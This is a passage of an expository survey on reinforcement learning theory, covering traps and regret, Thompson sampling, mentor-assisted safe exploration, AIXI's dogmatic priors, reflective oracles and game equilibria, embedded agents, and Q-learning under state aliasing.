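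Another example shows why slow recovery is not enough. A safe action always pays 1. In one environment, a second action always pays 0. In each of the others, the agent must first take the safe action some minimum number of times, which differs between environments. After that, the second action starts to pay 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has taken the safe action in total. An agent that has played safe for a million steps must give up the safe reward for another million steps to find out whether the bonus exists. If it keeps running such tests and there is no bonus, its average repeatedly falls to 1/2. If it stops testing, it misses the bonus in some other environment. No policy attains the best average in all of these environments, even though the agent can recover from any mistake in each of them.

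Ryabko and Hutter also show that in environments where some mistakes cannot be undone, the agent can still secure the average reward that remains attainable after the worst possible history. For the two doors, the result guarantees only an average reward of 0.

### Thompson sampling

Leike's own guarantee holds with or without traps. It concerns *Thompson sampling*, a method that William Thompson devised for bandits. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each environment in its class a probability, and updates these probabilities as percepts arrive. It draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If it is 70% sure that the left lever is better, it acts on that hypothesis with probability 0.7.

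In Leike's version, the agent keeps to each draw for a whole *effective horizon*, the number of steps that carries nearly all the discounted weight. A shorter trial could miss a reward at the end of a long path. Leike proved that for any countable class containing the true environment μ, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean:

E[V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ)] → 0

Here V* is the best value any policy can attain after the history hₜ. The environments may have hidden state, change over time or depend on the distant past.

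To see why this works, we can divide the agent's possible draws into three groups. Some are environments whose optimal policies also do well in the true environment. Others predict higher rewards than the true environment can give, so when the agent acts on one of these, the lower rewards it receives count as evidence against it. The rest predict rewards that are too low. Acting on one of them may teach the agent nothing, since the rewards may be just as low as predicted. But whenever the agent draws from the first group, it earns more than these environments predict, and they lose probability. The true environment belongs to the first group and its probability does not shrink to zero, so the agent keeps drawing from that group. Leike calls this argument easy to formalize for deterministic environments and uses different statistical tools for the general proof.

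An agent that is optimal in mean can still make mistakes late on. In an example from Leike, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and the agent occasionally leaves it to look for something better. Exploring takes two steps. After the first, turning back would be best, but the agent continues with the plan it sampled. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value at that point is at least 0.045 below the best attainable, and this happens infinitely often.

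### Why a past disaster does not count

At the two doors, a Thompson sampling agent that considers X and Y equally likely draws one of them at random and goes through the door that is best in that environment. Half the time it ends up in hell, where there is no gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value, since both are 0. Thompson sampling is therefore asymptotically optimal in this class, as Leike's theorem implies, but its expected regret is T/2.

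Every policy is asymptotically optimal here, including "always take the left door", because the history hₜ appears in both terms of the formula. The formula therefore doesn't count what the agent has already lost, whereas regret does.

Asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret only if the agent's past stops mattering. Leike therefore needs a condition of recoverability, stated in terms of discounted value instead of long-run averages:

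max over π of |E[V* after t − 1 steps of the optimal policy] − E[V* after t − 1 steps of π]| → 0

For large t, the agent's prospects must be almost as good as if it had acted optimally throughout, even if it follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 steps before switching to the optimal one.

Whether an environment meets this condition depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that after a mistake the agent must spend ten steps walking back without reward. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, those ten steps carry 65% of the remaining weight, however late the mistake occurs. Leike suggests weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, which make the effective horizon grow with time. Ten steps then carry about 39% of the remaining weight at step 100, but only 0.5% at step one million. With a growing horizon, every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable in this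 sense.

The proof has three steps. Recoverability ensures that the best value attainable from the agent's position approaches the best value attainable from any rival's position. Asymptotic optimality in mean ensures that the agent's own value approaches the best attainable from its position. Together they imply that, from some time t₀ on, the agent's discounted future reward falls short of any rival's by less than ε. The last step turns this into a statement about plain rewards. If H(m) is the effective horizon at step m, leaving out a share ε of the weight, then the regret after m steps is at most

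t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(m)·(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

If the horizon grows more slowly than m, dividing the regret bound by m leaves only ε in the limit, and ε can be as small as we like. Regret is therefore sublinear, but the argument doesn't show how quickly regret per step shrinks. The weights must also stay positive and never increase, since an agent that gives some steps little or no weight may act poorly on those steps.

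Without recoverability, regret can grow linearly even for an agent that knows the environment. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or 0.05 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option has a normalized discounted value of 0.1 and the second 0.05. The agent takes the first, and its regret grows by 0.05 at every step after that.

### Curiosity and the cat

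Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalize an agent for falling into a trap, and over a wide enough class of environments, it pushes the agent towards one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* for agents that are asymptotically optimal over all computable environments.

Their theorem has one further condition, the *No Heaven* assumption. In the true environment, the agent's value must not come arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent may receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its effective horizon. If this condition holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a plan of fixed length would bring the event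 about with at least some fixed positive probability. Cohen and colleagues proved the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the situation must take up a lasting share of the time for the event to count as accessible.

The event they have in mind is the agent's destruction. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer do anything that would destroy it. They argue that a person or an autopilot in that state has lost most of its abilities.

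The proof rests on a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose a robot knows a shortcut along a cliff edge, takes it nine times and then never again, although it keeps passing the turning. Suppose also that a second environment is identical except that the tenth trip leads to a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, so it belongs to the class. Since the robot never makes the tenth trip, it has the same experience in both environments and so behaves the same way. But in the second environment, it could reach a value of 1 each time it passes the turning, and under the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below that. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal.

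The same argument works for any number of trips, so an asymptotically optimal robot must take the shortcut infinitely often. If it falls with probability 1% each time, its chance of surviving 460 trips is about 1%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. One of the three researchers similarly worried as a child that people might be able to fly if they leapt from high enough up. He thought this improbable and never tried it, but it troubled him that he would never find out and might be missing out all the time.

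If the agent already earns nearly the maximum reward, no rival environment can offer much more, so it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far would keep exploring anyway. They include Thompson sampling among these agents and describe it as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike had left open whether it is.

The theorem sets no time limit, so destruction could come after a billion years. "Inaccessible" also covers some harmless cases, such as a robot whose engineers have fenced off the cliff. The result depends mostly on how broad the class of environments is. Nothing in the robot's experience suggests that the tenth trip leads to heaven, and if the class excluded such environments, the robot would have no reason to go. The theorem is therefore an argument against requiring optimality in every computable environment, and it applies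 to a particular agent only if that agent meets the requirement.

### Assume that the world forgives

One response is to keep the strong guarantees but consider only environments without traps. This is reasonable for board games and simulators. A program that loses a game of Go can start another, and the loss does not hurt its chances in later games.

The ergodicity assumption is harder to defend for a robot or a power grid. Cohen and colleagues compare it with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on the bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it disregards the possibility of catastrophe. They add that parents make the assumption nearly true for small children by arranging their surroundings so that a child may break an arm but not its neck. Engineers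 can do something similar for a machine, but the guarantee then depends on whether they have found all the traps.

A weaker assumption would allow traps as long as the agent can learn to recognize each one before reaching it. For example, a chemist can learn that a mixture explodes by testing a few grams. This assumption excludes the pair of doors, where the agent cannot learn anything before it chooses. It is hard to state as a property of the environment alone, because whether a warning is sufficient depends on what the agent already believes.

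### Ask someone who knows

Another response is to let the agent delegate actions to an advisor, as in Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*. In the two-door example, the agent delegates once, the advisor chooses heaven, and the regret is zero. Kosoy proved a regret bound for finite classes of finite MDPs, with traps and without restarts. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but takes an action itself only if it has good reason to think the action is safe, and otherwise delegates. A separate calculation, *more precise regret bound for drl*, shows how such a bound depends on the number of candidate MDPs, how quickly they settle into their long-run behaviour, and the probability that the advisor takes an optimal action.

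In a forum post on the method, Kosoy requires only that the advisor never take a catastrophic action and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. Kosoy considers even these requirements unrealistic for humans, and unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes that people cannot avoid themselves. The regret bound no longer holds if the advisor has even a small error rate. If the advisor enters a trap once in a thousand delegations and the agent delegates 200 times, the agent has an 18% chance of ending up in a trap, and its expected regret is linear.

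Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for the class of all computable environments. Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and its mentor's policy. The more it expects to learn by letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. When it acts for itself, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of handing over control goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that if Mentee's effective horizon is bounded, its value in the limit is at least that of the mentor's policy.

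Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that would give the agent a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee in one respect, because its prior covered the kinds of grid and mentor it met.

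Mentee's theorem has the same gap as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with the mentor only from Mentee's current position. If Mentee enters a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs, the theorem still holds, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only safe exploration, not overall safety.

More recent work closes this gap for finite MDPs. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) showed that avoiding catastrophe with a mentor's help is no harder than ordinary online learning, provided that what the mentor does in one situation is a guide to similar ones. It left open whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible actions and no second attempt could keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives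 an algorithm that does. Regret here compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is T − 1, so the guarantee implies that the probability of this outcome goes to zero as T grows. The mentor need not be optimal, so an agent with a timid mentor can meet the guarantee and still earn far less than the environment allows.

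### Maximize expected reward under a prior

The remaining response is to stop requiring the agent to succeed in every environment. A *Bayes-optimal* agent has a prior over the class of environments and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. It explores only when it expects doing so to increase its reward, so it can decline to test a shortcut along a cliff.

A Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring too early. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and spreads the rest over all possible steps, with early ones more likely. Its discount factor is 0.9. At the first step it should explore, since trying the second action once and then taking whichever action is better has an expected value of at least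 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the switch never happens is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.456. The agent never tries again, and if the switch happens at step 101, it loses half of the attainable reward forever. Laurent Orseau had earlier proved that no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring, given what they showed asymptotic optimality leads to.

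Stopping exploration early can also be the better policy where there is no danger. Leike describes a bandit with one lever that always pays 0.99 and 1,000 others, of which one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. The agent knows all this except which lever pays 1. Over 1,000 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the 0.99 lever and has a regret of 10. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 500.

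In the two-door example, a Bayes-optimal agent has a definite choice whenever its prior favours one environment. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.9 takes the left door and expects to earn 0.9T. Its regret is zero if the environment is X and T if it is Y. No agent could expect to earn more if the probability of 0.9 is well founded, but if it isn't, the agent has no chance to correct it.

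## Does a class of all computable environments solve the problem?

A Bayes-optimal agent's performance depends on its prior and the class of environments that the prior covers. In 2000 Hutter proposed the agent AIXI, whose class contains all computable environments. If the world is computable, this class includes the true environment, so it seems like the right class to choose.

### How AIXI learns

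For each environment ν in the class, let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. AIXI gives ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so an environment whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The weighted sum of all the environments is the *mixture* ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

After each percept, the environments that gave it a high probability gain weight relative to the others. AIXI follows the Bayes-optimal policy for the weighted mixture of environments, with discounted rewards. Hutter's class also includes programs that may run forever without producing the next percept, because no general method can filter them out.

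The mixture predicts well because no term in the sum is negative, so the probability ξ gives any sequence of percepts is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability under the true environment μ. Suppose μ is deterministic and its shortest program is 1,000 bits long. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence of percepts never falls below 2^(−1000). Each time the mixture gives the next percept a probability of 1/2 or less, its probability for the sequence falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the agent runs.

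Leike proves a similar result that also covers random environments. For any policy π and any true environment μ in the class, the value that the mixture predicts for π approaches the value that π really has:

V(π, ξ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 with probability one

These histories are the ones that π produces in μ, so the agent learns the value of its own policy, but not necessarily the values of other policies. Suppose an agent always pulls the left lever, and two environments respond identically to that lever but differently to the right one. Every pull multiplies the weights of both environments by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes, and the agent's beliefs about the right lever still come from its prior.

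### A prior that predicts hell

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's prior does too. The choice of language makes little difference to prediction. If another language needs 100 more bits to describe μ, the limit on poor predictions rises by 100. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice can be disastrous for an agent that acts.

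"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a *dogmatic prior*. We choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing". For each environment ν in AIXI's class, we define a copy that behaves exactly like ν while the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The copy is also in the class. We then move most of ν's weight, say 99%, to the copy.

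While the agent does nothing, ν and its copy make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The agent expects any other action to lead to hell with probability 99% and to a value of at most 1 otherwise, so the expected value of acting is at most 0.01. If it expects 0.02 from doing nothing, it will do nothing, even if pressing a button would give it a reward of 1 at every step. Yet the true environment has kept at least 1% of its original weight, so the limit on poor predictions has risen by less than seven.

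Orseau had already proved that a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring too soon. With a dogmatic prior, it can follow almost any policy, as long as the future reward it expects from that policy isn't too low. Nobody would choose such a contrived prior on purpose, but AIXI's definition doesn't exclude it, so anyone who relies on AIXI has to say which programming languages are acceptable for defining the prior, and why.

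If only the rewards from a fixed number of steps count, another language makes every policy optimal. Each program in this language begins with bits that determine at which steps the environment swaps the agent's two actions. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so every policy has the same expected reward.

One defence of AIXI is that it does best on average, but this depends on the prior used to weight the environments. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as a policy's average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike shows that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come as close as we like to the lowest possible score if the measure uses a different prior. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", also gets nearly the top score under some prior.

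### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A standard of optimality that doesn't depend on the prior would avoid this problem. Hutter proposed one in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). A policy is *Pareto optimal* over a class if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal if its prior gives each environment some weight, because a policy that beat it in this sense would have a higher average performance, weighted by the prior, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest by definition.

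Leike and Hutter proved that over the computable environments, every other policy passes as well. Suppose someone claims that a rival does at least as well as the idle policy, which always does nothing, in every environment and better in some. At some point the rival must be less likely than the idle policy to do nothing. We can construct an environment that produces the same percepts up to that point, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent does nothing at the next step and 0 forever if it does anything else. The idle policy earns more in that environment, so the claim is false.

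This environment is computable even if the policies are not, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. It repeats the two-door problem at the first point where the two policies choose different actions. It is also a finite POMDP, so Pareto optimality is just as uninformative over the narrower class of finite POMDPs.

### What the self-optimizing theorem requires

Hutter's paper also contains a positive result, the *self-optimizing theorem*. A policy is self-optimizing over a class of environments if, in every one of them, its average reward over a lifetime of m steps approaches the best possible average as m grows. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing over a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

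To prove this, let Δ be the self-optimizing policy's shortfall in average reward, averaged over the prior. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest prior-weighted reward, so its own averaged shortfall is at most Δ. The true environment μ contributes the policy's shortfall there times the prior weight w(μ), and no other environment's contribution is negative. The shortfall in the true environment is therefore at most Δ/w(μ). If w(μ) is 1/100 and Δ is 0.0001, the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most 0.01 per step on average. Δ goes to zero as m grows, so this bound does too.

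Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic MDPs, where self-optimizing policies exist. The theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI, because AIXI's class contains every computable environment, including those in the two-door example, and no policy is self-optimizing across all of them.

Removing the traps is not always enough. When rewards are discounted, the theorem covers ergodic MDPs only if the agent's horizon keeps growing over time. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can lock a Bayes-optimal agent into one policy even in an ergodic MDP. The prospect of zero reward for the whole horizon deters such an agent about as much as the prospect of hell does.

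Leike adds that the discounted version of the theorem has caused great confusion, because Hutter's statement of it leaves unclear which policy generates the histories. If some other policy explores enough, a Bayes-optimal agent that sees the resulting histories will learn to act well, but the agent's own policy may never produce such histories.

### Too powerful for its own class

AIXI's class also leaves out AIXI itself, because no program can compute the mixture that AIXI uses to make predictions. Suppose a program could, and that there are two possible percepts. A second program could then run the first at each step and produce whichever percept the mixture gave a lower probability. This second program would be an environment in the class, so the mixture could give the actual percept a probability of 1/2 or less only a limited number of times. But it would do so at every step, which is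 a contradiction.

AIXI itself is no easier to compute. Leike proves that it is not even *limit-computable*. Something is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the right answer, even if the program never indicates how close they are. Versions of AIXI that come within a fixed ε of optimal are limit-computable but still not computable.

If two AIXIs share a world, each one's environment contains the other, so neither environment is computable. Each agent's class then excludes its true environment, and the theorems about prediction no longer apply. Adding AIXI to the class doesn't obviously help, since the Bayes-optimal agent for the larger class may lie outside that class too.

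Game theorists met this difficulty earlier. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, each with a prior over the others' strategies. A player's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior has a grain of truth and every player is Bayes-optimal, play comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε this way.

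The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the Bayes-optimal strategies for priors over that same class. Small examples exist for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One class contains, for each step t, the strategy "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the version that never defects first. A Bayes-optimal player who expects one of these strategies cooperates until a defection seems close, then defects for good, which is also a strategy in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the class no longer contains all of its Bayes-optimal strategies.

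### An oracle that can toss a coin

Leike and colleagues' solution relies on *reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program cannot settle by itself. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program can also consult the oracle, so some questions are about the oracle's own answers.

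This can lead to a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong because the program then always outputs 0, and one that always answers no is wrong because the program then always outputs 1.

A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers with a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case where a random answer is allowed. For programs that may never halt, the oracle also divides the probability of not halting between the outputs 0 and 1.

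Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and, at stage k, looks for approximate answers to the first k of them. It can check in finite time whether these answers are consistent with what the programs do in k steps. If they are, it refines them and adds another question. If no refinement works, it backtracks. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so the answers converge.

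A reflective oracle lets us replace the computable environments with a larger class, the environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. This class contains the mixture over its environments and the optimal policies. To choose between two actions with values V₁ and V₂, an agent asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V₁ − V₂)/2 does so with probability above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and both actions are equally good. Without the oracle, an agent that can only approximate the two values may never find out whether they are equal.

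Bayes-optimal agents over this class can therefore appear in each other's environments without making each other misspecified.

### Do the players reach an equilibrium?

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies when the players know which game they are repeating. The 2016 paper suggested this but didn't construct the strategy class or prove the result. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) does both. It also corrects the earlier claim that each player must know that the others are Bayesian.

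The result looks surprising in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random, yet a Bayes-optimal player never needs to randomize. Foster and Young argued in 2001 that after shifting the payoffs by small random amounts, the two sides almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players never randomize and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued shifts. The oracle's answers about programs that never halt also affect the mixture, and can make the two values exactly equal.

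If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayes-optimal players of matching pennies with dogmatic priors. The first, who wins on a match, repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three and could win every round by always showing heads. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither changes its routine, because each expects zero reward forever if it does.

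Thompson samplers do better, because Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean over the oracle class. For each player, the game and the other players together form a single environment in that class, so for every ε > 0, the probability that the player is within ε of its best response approaches 1. This holds in any computable game with any finite number of players, even if they start without knowing that other players exist. With a limit-computable oracle, the players' strategies are limit-computable too.

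The players approach an equilibrium only in the situations they reach. They may still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves nobody makes. The result also excludes what they lost in traps along the way. All of them must use the same reflective oracle, so the guarantee does not cover two strangers who resolve the ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it may suit members of a common culture.

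### An agent inside its world

All these agents are still modeled as separate from the worlds they act in. In the usual model, which Leike calls dualistic, the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. This model is accurate for a chess-playing program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is simulating the player.

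A robot's program runs on a computer in the same world as the robot, and other parts of that world can damage, copy or rewrite the program. An environment in AIXI's class can ignore AIXI's actions from some step on, but it cannot change how AIXI chooses them. Expanding the class doesn't remove this limitation, because it follows from the definition of an environment.

The most direct remedy is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and use the mixture to predict both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail to learn a trivial environment, one where each reward equals the last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never reliably assigns high probability to the matching reward. These sequences are not computable, so they lie outside what the mixture was built to predict, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever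 choose one. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities so that they always sum to one solves the problem in deterministic environments.

Reflective oracles help here too, because an agent that uses one can represent its own policy. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own future actions as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and predicts what it will do afterwards. Catt and colleagues assumed a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI, and Wyeth and colleagues constructed such a class.

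*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent as well as its surroundings. The prior favours universes that short programs can generate, and a universe with two copies of one agent takes a shorter program than a universe with two unrelated agents. An agent with this prior therefore treats its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do.

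Suppose two copies of such an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. But an agent that is sure its copy will act as it does compares 0.6 with 0.2 and cooperates.

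Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give their agents a grain of truth, and prove that such agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of other agents. But an agent's belief about an action it never takes may still come from the prior alone. If an agent wrongly believes that its copy will defect no matter what the agent does, it will defect too, and will never see what would have happened if it had cooperated.

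## What does Q-learning do when the state it sees is not Markov?

Unlike AIXI, most working agents reduce their history to a small state, such as the last few video frames, and run an algorithm designed for MDPs as if that state contained everything relevant. The standard example is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. If the state leaves out something relevant, Q-learning often still converges, but the resulting policy can be almost worthless.

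### The update and its theorem

Q-learning keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. These totals are not rescaled by 1 − γ as values were earlier, so with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 they lie between 0 and 10. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry of the table:

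Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target is r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′, and the learning rate α determines how far the entry moves towards the target. If the entry is 5, the target is 7 and α is 0.1, the new entry is 5.2. The agent can follow any exploration policy while it learns, because the target always assumes the best next action.

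In a finite MDP with bounded rewards, the table converges to the optimal values with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Setting α = 1/n on the nth visit to an entry satisfies the learning-rate condition.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) shows where the convergence proof needs the Markov property. Each target is an expected value plus noise that averages to zero. Let F(Q) be the table of expected targets when the current table is Q. Applying F to two different tables multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Therefore, only the table of optimal values satisfies Q = F(Q), and the updates move Q towards it on average. This argument uses the same F at every step, which is valid because the Markov property ensures that, for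 a given Q, the expected target depends only on s and a. Without the Markov property, F changes with the history. Each version of F still shrinks differences, but different versions may move Q towards different tables.

### Two states that look alike

An agent moves between two hidden states, X and Y, which look the same to it. This is called *state aliasing*.

| Hidden state | Action L | Action R |
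|---|---|---|
| X | pays 1, leads to Y | pays 0, stays in X |
| Y | pays 0, stays in Y | pays 1, leads to X |

An agent that knew the hidden state would play L in X and R in Y. It would earn 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 10 when γ = 0.9. A Q-learning agent sees only one state, so its table has two entries, Q(L) and Q(R).

Suppose it explores by choosing L 90% of the time. L always leads to Y and R always leads to X, so the agent spends 90% of its time in Y. R pays only in Y, so it pays 0.9 on average, while L pays 0.1. The table converges to

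Q(R) = 0.9 + 0.9 · Q(R) = 9

Q(L) = 0.1 + 0.9 · Q(R) = 8.2

The learned policy is therefore to always play R. An agent that does this gets at most one reward, because after its first step it is in X, where R gives no reward. R looked good only because the agent rarely played it. If the agent had played L 10% of the time while exploring, the two values would be swapped, and the learned policy would be to always play L, which is just as bad.

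The only deterministic policies without memory are "always L" and "always R", and neither does well here. A policy that plays L with probability p earns 2p(1 − p) per step in the long run. This is highest at p = 1/2, where the policy earns 5. Majeed cites a general 1994 result by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan that the optimal policy in a POMDP can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic policy without memory.

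### The MDP that Q-learning solves instead

These limits follow from a theorem in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024). The theorem requires the process to be ergodic under the exploration policy, meaning that for each pair of visible state and action, the average reward and the frequencies of the next visible states converge in the long run. The agent must also keep returning to each pair, and the learning rate must be one over the number of visits, roughly as above. The table then converges with probability one, whatever its initial entries.

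The limit is the table of optimal values for an *auxiliary MDP*. Its states are the visible states, and its rewards and transition probabilities are the long-run averages. When the environment is a POMDP, the reward in the auxiliary MDP is

r̄(s, a) = Σ P(x | s) · r(x, a)

where the sum is over the hidden states x, and P(x | s) is the share of visits to s on which the hidden state is x. This share depends on the exploration policy, so the auxiliary MDP does too.

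In the example, the auxiliary MDP has a single state, where L gives a reward of 0.1 and R gives 0.9. It correctly predicts that the exploration policy, which plays L 90% of the time, receives an average reward of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 per step. It is wrong about other policies because it treats the share of time the agent spends in X and Y as fixed, when other policies would change it. A later section explains how an environment that contains a predictor of the agent can cause a similar problem with no hidden state.

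### Random policies and clocks

Engineers often add a term to Q-learning that rewards randomness in the policy. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, proved that this version also converges to the solution of an auxiliary MDP with the same extra term. Their theorem covers any *agent state*, a summary that the agent updates using the summary's previous value, the latest action and the latest observation. They consider the learned policy's randomness a big advantage, since random policies can beat deterministic ones when the agent state leaves something out.

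In the X/Y example, the advantage depends on how random the policy is. With the usual entropy term, the learned policy plays each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where a lower β means more randomness. At β = 1 it plays R 69% of the time and earns 0.43 per step, close to the best possible without memory. At β = 10 it plays R more than 99.9% of the time and earns almost nothing. The entropy term limits how strongly the agent acts on its mistaken preference for R, but doesn't correct that preference.

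Letting the policy depend on the time step would help more. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) defines periodic policies as those that repeat a fixed cycle of rules, such as one for odd steps and another for even steps. Playing L on odd steps and R on even steps earns 1 at every step except possibly the first, even though the agent never observes the hidden state. To learn such a policy, the agent keeps a separate table for each step of the cycle, and Sinha and colleagues proved that these tables converge too.

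The exploration policy still matters. If the agent plays L 90% of the time at every step, the two tables converge to the same values, and R has the higher value in both. If the agent leans, however slightly, towards L on odd steps and R on even steps, the tables converge to the alternating policy.

### Small errors in value, large errors in action

How wrong can the learned values be? Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, compared two predictions of the next observation, one from the agent state and action, the other from the full history and action. If the two differ by at most ε after every history (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give any event), the learned values are within

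ε/(1 − γ)²

of the optimal values given the full history. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, which is the whole scale.

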